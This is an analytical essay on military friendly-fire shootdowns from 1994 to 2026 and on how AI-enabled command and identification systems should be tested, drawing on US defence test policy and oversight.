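In 1994 a pilot misidentified the helicopters and his wingman accepted the identification. In 2003 software misidentified the aircraft, and the Army had trained the operators to trust the software.

The crew's IFF query was a weak check because the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile already included the lack of an IFF reply. When the Tornado didn't reply, the crew may have felt that they had confirmed the classification, but they had only observed the same lack of a reply again. May's "Tally two" had a similar weakness.

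The crew's training encouraged them to react quickly and fire early. It covered generic threats instead of the ones in Iraq, and did not cover false alarms. The inquiry thought the software might have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for a radar, quite possibly their own. The inquiry found no fault with the crew.

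Their trust also had some basis. Patriots successfully engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But this record cannot show how often the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. That error rate matters a great deal when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, and coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days.

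If the software had labelled all nine missiles correctly and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 1,000, it would have given nine true warnings and 41 false ones, so 82 per cent of its warnings would have been wrong. At least half of its warnings would have been right only if it had mislabelled no more than about one friendly flight in 4,600.

The error rate is invented, and many flights never came near a Patriot. The nine missiles were also ballistic, and McCarthy mentions no anti-radiation missiles fired by Iraq. If Iraq fired none, every "anti-radiation missile" the software reported during the war was a false alarm, no matter how rarely the software made that mistake.

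The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot's main actions. McCarthy recommends training them to judge a target's flight for themselves and to override the software when it is wrong. Neither change would have helped much on its own that night, because the Tornado was diving and a person looking at the same track had little else to go on. To correct a classification, an operator needs evidence that the software lacks and enough time to use it. The missing data link could have supplied the evidence, but the crew would still have had to look at it within a minute.

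### The cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for one of the missiles. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at another F/A-18 about a minute behind the first, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

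The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), it describes rapid missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* is the fullest public summary and quotes the investigators at length.

Several systems were malfunctioning. The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment and sometimes displayed out-of-date returns. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing.

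It is unclear whether the IFF problem was a component failure. A Navy officer told reporters that it concerned "interoperability" and affected ships across the fleet. The cause could have been faulty software, or programs that each worked correctly but did not work together. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the cruiser and many other warships use.

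The faults alone do not explain the shot, because a crew that knows its IFF is unreliable can allow for it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over in the cruiser's control room while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF malfunction. Others aboard had seen the system fail often. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the failures were not reported up the chain of command clearly enough for decision-makers to know which sensors and links they could rely on.

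The cruiser directed air defence for the carrier group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. The Army helicopter detachment in 1994 had been similarly cut off from the air component's planners.

Unlike in 1994, when nobody aboard the AWACS told the F-15 pilots to stop, people called for a ceasefire during the Red Sea shootdown, but the cruiser's crew ignored the calls or did not hear them. The Navy statement quoted by Janes lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, which presumably means that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough.

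The investigators held the captain responsible because they judged his decision wrong on the information he had. But they also wrote, in a passage that Task & Purpose quotes, that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the punishments reflected both findings, because the Navy withheld them along with the names.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, gave the official account in a brief statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It attributes the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and says an investigation was under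 way.

Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter might be responsible. The newspaper's sources were three unnamed people familiar with the initial reports. Press reports describe a single F/A-18 that may have fired three missiles. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* points out that CENTCOM had never specified ground or air weapons, so these reports do not contradict it, although many readers will have taken "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground.

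The evidence for what happened in the air is weaker. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) discusses footage that seems to show the Kuwaiti pilot attacking from close enough to recognise the F-15E by eye. In an early report, TWZ inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles were small and fired from behind. If they were heat-seeking, the crews may have had no warning before the explosions.

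No official finding on the cause seems to have followed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still relies on CENTCOM's March announcement and does not mention an F/A-18.

If the press reports are right, this is the closest of the later cases to 1994, because a fighter pilot would have attacked friendly aircraft at short range in daylight. But enemy aircraft were a danger over the Gulf. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* notes that a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that same week. The public does not know whether the IFF worked, what Kuwaiti controllers told the pilot, or whether anyone gave permission to fire. The New Lines headline links the incident to AI, but CENTCOM's statement does not.

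Another case is too recent to use. On 4 December 2026, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment is that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16.

### Where the pattern recurs

| | Black Hawks, 1994 | Tornado, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 |
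|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken for | Iraqi helicopters | A missile attacking a radar | An anti-ship missile | Unknown |
| What the main parts did | Radios and radar worked; IFF gave at most a brief friendly reading | Software applied its criteria; the Tornado sent no IFF reply | IFF and data link worked only intermittently | Unknown |
| Better information elsewhere | Aboard the AWACS and at Incirlik | Probably at battalion headquarters | On the carrier and elsewhere on the cruiser | Unknown |
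| Who could have stopped the shot | Both pilots, the AWACS crew, the airborne command element | The battery's crew, within about a minute | The captain, his crew, anyone whose ceasefire call got through | Unknown, apart from whoever fired |
| Component failure? | Unproven | Probably, in the Tornado's IFF | Yes, though the IFF fault may have been an interaction failure | Unknown |

In the three cases with a public investigation, the people who fired were missing information and did not know how much. That information was available nearby each time. The AWACS crew had spoken to the Black Hawk pilots, the Patriot battery's headquarters was at the same camp, and other sailors on the Gettysburg knew that the IFF was unreliable. IFF also failed to protect the aircraft in all three cases.

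Equipment faults mattered more in the later cases, but mainly because the people who needed to know about them had not been told. If a cockpit warning had shown that the Tornado's IFF was not working, the crew could have followed the procedure for flying without it, although the inquiry found the instructions for this misleading. On the Gettysburg, a proper handover between shifts might have made the new team more cautious. The later cases therefore repeat the 1994 failure to pass on information, but the claim that no component failed does not apply to them.

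A mistaken identification also tends to endanger more than one aircraft. Wickson and May each destroyed a helicopter, the Gettysburg fired at two jets, and Kuwait's forces shot down three. Once people believe they are under attack or have found the enemy, they are likely to judge the next aircraft in light of that belief, so a safeguard that works only after the first shot can still save lives.

The biggest difference is how much time the shooters had. Wickson fired eight minutes after his first radar contact, at slow helicopters that threatened nobody. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and both they and the Gettysburg's crew thought a missile was coming. A rule to ask and wait would probably have saved the Black Hawks. But on a ship or in a missile battery under attack, the necessary information has to be on the screen before the crew needs to ask for it.

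### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Losing an aircraft prompts an investigation, but investigators rarely study cases where a crew nearly fired and then held back. The near miss off the Truman is well documented largely because the same cruiser had just shot down another jet. Nobody seems to have counted the radar locks on Black Hawks before April 1994.

This makes it hard to say how dangerous the common pattern is. Suppose that on 90 per cent of missions, somebody in the network lacks important information that somebody else has. Even if such gaps had no effect on the risk of a shootdown, there would be a 73 per cent chance of finding one in all three of the well-documented cases. If gaps occurred on only 30 per cent of missions, that chance would be about 3 per cent, and finding one in all three cases would be much stronger evidence that gaps add to the risk. Nobody has measured the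 true figure. But the Defense Science Board found in 2005 that Patriots, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships could not always share their data, so gaps were probably common on missions that ended safely too.

The case that the gaps mattered therefore rests on tracing each accident step by step, not on counting accidents. An investigator's method can also influence the findings. McCarthy used a model designed to find poor coordination and found plenty of it, but the RAF inquiry found much of it without that model.

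In one campaign, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, a crude loss rate of roughly one in 20,000. That rate comes from a single month with very few enemy aircraft and more than 60 Patriot units on the ground, so it would be a poor guide to the risk around a carrier group in the Red Sea. It also leaves out friendly aircraft that were nearly shot down. The battery that shot down the Tornado carried a data recorder. If other batteries did too, the Army could have counted how often the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire.

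## How should AI-enabled command systems be tested in light of the case?

While the F-15 pilots closed in on the helicopters, the AWACS was receiving friendly IFF replies from near the position that Wickson had reported. GAO adds that the pilots twice told the AWACS crew that electronic identification had failed. The AWACS therefore had much of the information needed to identify the helicopters, and software that combined it with the pilots' reports could have raised an alarm minutes before the shootdown. That possibility is the strongest argument for an AI-enabled command system, a network of sensors, software and people in which machine learning helps to merge data, identify objects or propose actions.

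The software would have had to do four things:

1. Take the contact's position from the pilot's call or the fighter's radar.
2. Search for IFF replies from near that position.
3. Look up their codes in the day's orders.
4. Warn the pilots and the controllers if a code belonged to a coalition aircraft.

The look-up could easily have gone wrong, because the helicopters were sending the wrong Mode I code and a program that checked only Mode I would have rejected them. But their Mode II codes matched the Air Tasking Order, so a program that checked those would have identified both, even though the order gave no times for them.

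A programmer could have written all of this in 1994 without machine learning. Machine learning would help more with clues that don't arrive as codes. Speech recognition could have caught the helicopter pilots' report that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", and a look-up table could have identified "Lima" as Irbil, which the en route controller never did. A tracking model could then have estimated where two helicopters on that route would come out from behind the mountains. Each member of the AWACS crew had part of this information, and software with access to all of it would not have depended on one officer thinking to tell another.

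### How software could make the same mistake

An alarm does not help if it goes to the wrong person or the recipient ignores it. The senior director had not responded to the attention arrow or to the returning H, and might not have responded to another symbol on the same console. The warning would have had to reach the pilots, or at least the no-fly-zone controller, who was talking to them.

Software could also have made things worse. If it had predicted friendly flights from the schedule, its predictions would have depended on how a programmer had handled the words "as required". The program might have allowed for the helicopters to be flying at any time of day, or it might have found no take-off time and treated them as not flying at all.

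Tracking programs commonly delete a track after a set period without a signal. The AWACS lost the helicopters' signals at 10:11 and the crew dropped their symbol at 10:21, so a program with a ten-minute limit would have repeated the crew's mistake in the same minute. Pilots might also have found the program more convincing than the crew. A pilot who hears "Clean there" knows that a controller has looked at a screen, whereas a display that gives a 97 per cent probability of no friendly aircraft looks like the result of a thorough search, even if the software never received the helicopters' plans.

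A good average score can hide this kind of failure. Suppose 50 coalition aircraft fly in a day, two of them helicopters. A tool correctly identifies 99 per cent of the other 48 but never identifies a helicopter, because helicopters are missing from its data. Its overall score is about 95 per cent. A tester who saw only that figure might well approve the tool, even though its answer "no friendly match" would give no indication of whether a helicopter was friendly.

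Image recognition has a similar weakness. A camera on a fighter could film a helicopter for longer than Wickson's brief glances, and software could compare the film with thousands of pictures. But software trained on the Army's photographs, which were taken from the ground and showed helicopters without external fuel tanks, would have had the same gap in its training as the pilots.

One sensible limit would be to let the software warn that a target may be friendly but never confirm that it is hostile. IFF already works this way. Over northern Iraq, a false warning of friendly aircraft would have meant another pass at two slow helicopters. A ship under missile attack could be sunk because of a false warning, so its crew would need to know how often the tool warns falsely and how often it fails to warn.

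### What current tools have shown

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network connecting the sensors and weapons of all the services and of allies. Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, puts data from many sensors on one map and uses machine learning to pick out possible targets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the Pentagon's independent office for checking whether new systems work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry for CJADC2 or Maven among the joint programmes, though the office sent Senate appropriators two reports on a related system, the Joint Fires Network. CJADC2 and Maven may still have been tested, because some test reports are classified.

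The Air Force has described its own trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in more detail. The participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the first trial, they worked with software developers for two weeks in Las Vegas to build small programs that each help with one part of a decision. ExecutiveGov reports that the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, which gave the Air Force a baseline for measuring what the new software added. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reported faster and better decisions.

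The best-known figures come from the second trial, in the summer of 2025. The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without it, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025). Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* gives the same figures and describes them as initial results. In a run that September, the software produced workable plans in tens of seconds, compared with minutes or tens of minutes for people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

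A baseline strengthens a trial of this kind because it lets the organisers separate the effect of the software from the skill of the crew. But the F-15 pilots did not lack speed. If a tool had given Wickson a plan of attack in ten seconds, there would have been even less time for someone to stop him.

More options can also slow people down. A battle manager who spends ten seconds on each plan needs 30 seconds to read three plans from a human team, but 15 minutes to read 90 from the software. In practice the software would rank its plans and the manager would look at the top few, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of plans.

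The headline figures also cannot show what happens when the software's data leave out a friendly aircraft. The second trial took place at an unclassified site, so its organisers could imitate Mode IV codes and full rules of engagement, which are secret, but could not use the real ones. They therefore could not have found a mismatch between two units' real codes, such as the one in 1994. This limited the trial's realism, although the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, quotes the host squadron's commander as saying that the squadron tests new tools in "conditions that resemble real-world battle management".

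The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical measures of an AI system may not correspond directly to how well it performs in operations. For example, a tool could label recorded radar tracks almost perfectly but not help a pilot who never receives the labels.

### What to test, judging by 1994

Testers should use the crews who will operate the system next, from every service that will fly, with the procedures and software settings they will use. Each unit should bring its own copy of the orders. If the organisers of a test in 1994 had printed one set for everybody, they would have missed that the helicopter unit's copy left out the second Mode I code. For the same reason, testers should run an AI tool on the data feeds it will have in service, including their gaps, rather than on a cleaned-up dataset.

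The test should also measure whether information held anywhere in the network reaches the person about to fire. For 14 April 1994, the record is good enough to do this in retrospect:

| Information about the helicopters | Where it was | How long before the missiles |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule that included Irbil | Communications centre at Incirlik | Since the previous evening |
| The pilots' report that they were leaving for Irbil | En route controller | 36 minutes |
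| First friendly IFF replies near Wickson's contact | AWACS equipment | About 7 minutes |
| Continuous friendly replies | AWACS equipment | About 4 minutes |

None of this information reached the F-15 pilots. In a test, the organisers could enter such information at one point in the network and measure how long it takes to reach the cockpit. The table also shows that a tool that matched signals to contacts more quickly could save a few of the last seven minutes, while connecting it to the communications centre would have given the pilots a whole night's notice.

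Testers should compare the process models of the people and the software, meaning how each represents the situation. They can stop the exercise without warning, ask everyone which friendly aircraft are in the zone and where, and record what the software shows at that moment. If testers had done this at 10:22 on 14 April, some people would have placed the helicopters near the edge of the zone, some would have said they were on the ground, and some would have reported no friendly aircraft at all, while the display would have shown no symbol.

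An empty area on a screen may mean that the sensors searched there and found nothing, or that they could not detect anything there. Testers should check that the software distinguishes between the two. It should also be able to show a friendly aircraft whose position is unknown. The AWACS crew needed that option when they decided to drop the Black Hawks' symbol.

A system that passes its tests can become unsafe when something connected to it changes, as happened repeatedly over northern Iraq. With an AI tool, the change could be a software update, but it could equally be a new code plan, a different radar or a crew trained on last year's version. The unit responsible should keep a short set of test scenarios and rerun them after any such change.

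Finally, someone has to keep monitoring the system after it enters service. The most useful things to count are close calls, such as a fighter locking its radar onto a friendly aircraft or a crew overriding a wrong label. The unit using the system also needs to know the total number of encounters, because ten close calls in 20 encounters are much more alarming than ten in 20,000. A fall in overrides may mean that the tool has improved or that the crew has stopped checking it.

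### One scenario, with pass marks

Suppose an air force wants to buy a tool that combines radar, IFF and flight plans, and labels every contact as friendly, hostile or unknown. In the test, two Army helicopters fly through mountains on a route that appears in their own unit's plan but not in the air force's schedule. Two fighters search the same area, supported by a crew using the tool in a command aircraft. The fighter pilots receive only the information they would have on a normal day.

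The organisers run the scenario 60 times in a simulator with friendly helicopters that are not on the schedule, and another 60 times with hostile helicopters in their place. In 20 further runs, they make the tool label a friendly aircraft as hostile to see whether the crew notices. They repeat the runs without the tool, using crews of similar experience, and fly the scenario ten times with real, unarmed aircraft to check that the simulator is realistic.

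| Measure | Pass mark | What happened in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first friendly signal near the contact to a warning in the cockpit | Under 60 seconds in all 60 runs | No warning in about seven minutes |
| Display after the mountains hide the helicopters | "Friendly, position uncertain" in every run | The crew removed the symbol |
| Knowledge of the helicopters when the organisers pause the exercise | Everyone who can fire or stop an attack knows that they may be airborne in the zone | Those people thought that they had landed, or did not know about them |
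| Simulated attacks on friendly helicopters | None | Both helicopters destroyed |
| Hostile helicopters that the crew treats as friendly | No more than without the tool | No hostile helicopters present |
| False "hostile" labels that the crew catches | At least 18 of 20 | The wingman accepted the lead pilot's label |

The pass marks are a matter of judgement, but the number of runs affects what they can show. If the tool gives its warning in time in all 60 runs, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time in this scenario. This standard is strict in that a tool that fails on average once in 100 runs would still have a 45 per cent chance of missing the pass mark, but it is also lax in that a commander might find even that failure rate too high. After a single failure, the testers should therefore find the cause before deciding whether to reject the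 tool.

The runs with hostile helicopters would expose a tool that called every contact friendly. The runs with false labels test whether the crew catches the tool's mistakes. In 2003, the crew of a Patriot battery had little evidence to question its software. If a crew in this test catches only five of 20 wrong labels, requiring a person to approve the tool's decisions gives much less protection than the formal procedure implies.

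After a system passes, the organisers should change one connected part and run a shorter version of the test. For example, they could send a new IFF code to the fighters and leave it out of the helicopter unit's orders. A tool that looked up only Mode I codes would probably fail this test, and the developers could add a Mode II check before anyone relied on it.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

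The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

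The directive covers weapons but exempts unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Identification software built into a fighter's targeting equipment would probably fall under it. A separate tool at headquarters or aboard an AWACS probably would not, even if a pilot fired because of the tool's identification. In 1994 people identified the target and fired, and the aircraft with the best information was unarmed, so a similar shootdown today could happen largely outside the directive.

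The directive also exempts some automatic defences from its highest level of review, in which three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision, provided that they do not select people as targets. Patriot batteries and Navy cruisers do broadly this kind of work. Patriots shot down friendly jets in 2003, and a cruiser shot one down in 2024. Commanders need such weapons to react quickly, and the weapons must still be tested, but the exemption does not mean that the risk of friendly fire is low.

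Command tools fit better under Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI, whether or not they are weapons. It implements the policy in Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which took effect on the same day. Together, the directive and the manual contain most of what the 1994 case calls for:

| Lesson from 1994 | 2023 directive on weapons | 2024 manual on AI |
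|---|---|---|
| Use real crews and procedures | Realistic tests, with training and tactics in place | Test the AI with its operators and the rest of the system |
| Get information to the shooter in time | Attacks must stay within the commander's limits on time and area | Measure how quickly the system responds to its user |
| Compare what people and software believe | Interfaces must give clear feedback on the system's status | Assess whether people can interpret the AI's decisions |
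| Retest after connected parts change | Watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests | Keep pace with changes to the AI and its integration |
| Monitor after deployment | Set standards for collecting data in service | Continue testing during operations |

The manual's guidance on test data is particularly good. Developers may tune a model on data similar to its training set, but the testers must keep an independent set that the developers never see. That set has to include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. For the 1994 case, it would need to include pictures of Black Hawks with fuel tanks, taken from above, and examples of helicopters transmitting the wrong code.

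The manual's main weakness is its narrow scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon considered its methods for testing them too immature. Its procedures therefore do not cover a language model that drafts plans of attack within a command tool. DOT&E now intends to overhaul its test manuals, so this may change.

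The second weakness, which is harder to correct, is that the rules mostly apply to a system that one programme buys, and they require tests of how that system's parts work together. In 1994 the worst gaps were between the Army's helicopters and the Air Force's fighters, which belonged to different programmes and were in different places. The manager of an AI tool for the AWACS could follow the manual carefully and never learn that another service's flight plans go to a different office.

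The Department of Defense has also published two guidebooks for earlier tests, during development: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), which deals with autonomous systems. Development is a good time to find a faulty look-up, but it is too early to test with the crews and orders of a particular operation.

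Congress may add to these rules. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would be the closest match to the monitoring that northern Iraq lacked. The draft was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the committee's text with the version the House had passed.

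### Who would do the testing?

The Pentagon cut its independent test office, DOT&E, shortly after giving it more work. The manual on AI took effect in December 2024. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September. Over the same year, the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

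By these figures, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly four. This is a crude measure, because some staff are administrators and the figures leave out military personnel. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and that some were overseeing programmes in fields they did not know. The staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) emphasises the same danger, but GAO did not identify a case in which this had already happened.

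Some of the programmes that left the list are no cause for concern because they had finished testing, merged or ended. For command networks, it is more worrying that the reorganisation abolished the directorates for net-centric, space and missile defence systems and for emerging technologies, though new units for cyber and space may have taken over part of their work. Hegseth defended the wider reform of weapons buying by arguing that the Pentagon should accept more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. That could be right where troops badly need a new weapon, but a fault in how two services' systems work together is very likely to stay hidden until an operation uses both.

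Leveson's term "asynchronous evolution" describes the situation well. One part of the Pentagon wrote broader rules for testing AI, while another reduced the staff who oversee such tests. The Senate draft would continue the pattern by making DOT&E responsible for checking that autonomous systems work as intended, in a year when the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

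The office also lacks some necessary equipment. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, lists representative command networks among the things the Pentagon still needs for testing attacks that involve several services. It also calls for a joint simulation of air defences that would include sensors, weapons and command networks from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency. Without these, the office can test an AI tool with its own crew fairly well, but it will have trouble finding out whether a Navy radar's information reaches an Army battery.

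DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations in the 2025 financial year. In some of the others, the tested system did not represent the one that troops would receive. DOT&E could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them (36 per cent) effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years, though 11 systems are too few to prove a decline. Common problems included poor network connections and equipment that did not suit its operators, both of which were also present in the 1994 case.

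### Cost, endless combinations and an old case

A full exercise with several services is expensive, and the aircraft in it are unavailable for other work. DOT&E says that range safety, security, cost and logistics all limit live tests. Simulation is cheaper, but showing that it matches reality also costs money. DOT&E rejected only two test documents in 2025, and neither provided the resources needed to show this.

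Live flights are the most expensive part of testing and come last, so testers can start with much cheaper steps. Comparing two units' orders takes an afternoon, and replaying recorded data costs little more. Replaying the AWACS tape from 14 April could show whether a new tool would have found the friendly replies and how soon. It could not show how a crew would have reacted to the warning, so the next step is a simulator. Live flights are then needed mainly to check the simulator. CNAS also recommends adapting test safety rules to AI and autonomous systems, partly to make tests more efficient. This should help with uncrewed aircraft, but a test like the one above puts pilots in the air and needs the usual precautions.

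A more fundamental problem is that nobody can test every combination of conditions. Twenty network conditions that can each be normal or faulty combine in more than a million ways. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which partly addresses this by choosing runs so that every combination of states within any small group of conditions occurs at least once. For 20 such conditions, as few as eight well-chosen runs cover every pair.

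Testing elements of the system in pairs would not have reproduced the shootdown, which required several conditions to coincide on the same morning. But it would have exposed some of the faults behind the accident, such as the incompatible radios and the two versions of the Air Tasking Order. Testers who correct the faults they find this way also prevent many larger combinations of faults without having to imagine them.

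Someone still has to list the 20 conditions. Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance could help, because it starts from a possible accident and works back to the information and orders needed to prevent it. Montes applied the method to an Air Force flight test, compared the resulting safety plan with a traditional one, and surveyed professional testers about its usefulness. His work covered the safety of the test itself as well as the design of the aircraft, so it is a useful precedent, but it doesn't prove that the method would find the right scenarios for a command network.

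Another objection is that an accident from 1994 is a poor guide to systems that use AI. The crews in northern Iraq shared much of their information by voice and some on paper. A modern network can automatically send a helicopter's position to every fighter, which would remove the most obvious cause of the shootdown. Newer tools can also fail in ways that had no equivalent then, such as by giving a confident wrong answer about an object unlike anything in their training data.

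This objection is right about what the case leaves out, but less so about modern data links. The cruiser Gettysburg's data link dropped out repeatedly in 2024 before the crew shot down a jet from their own carrier. More connections also create more places where one service can change something without telling another. The 1994 case is therefore a good source of test scenarios that any command network should pass, but passing them would not be enough. The crews over northern Iraq did not face an enemy who imitated friendly signals, and a tool that warns pilots whenever it detects a friendly signal would give such an enemy a good reason to imitate one.
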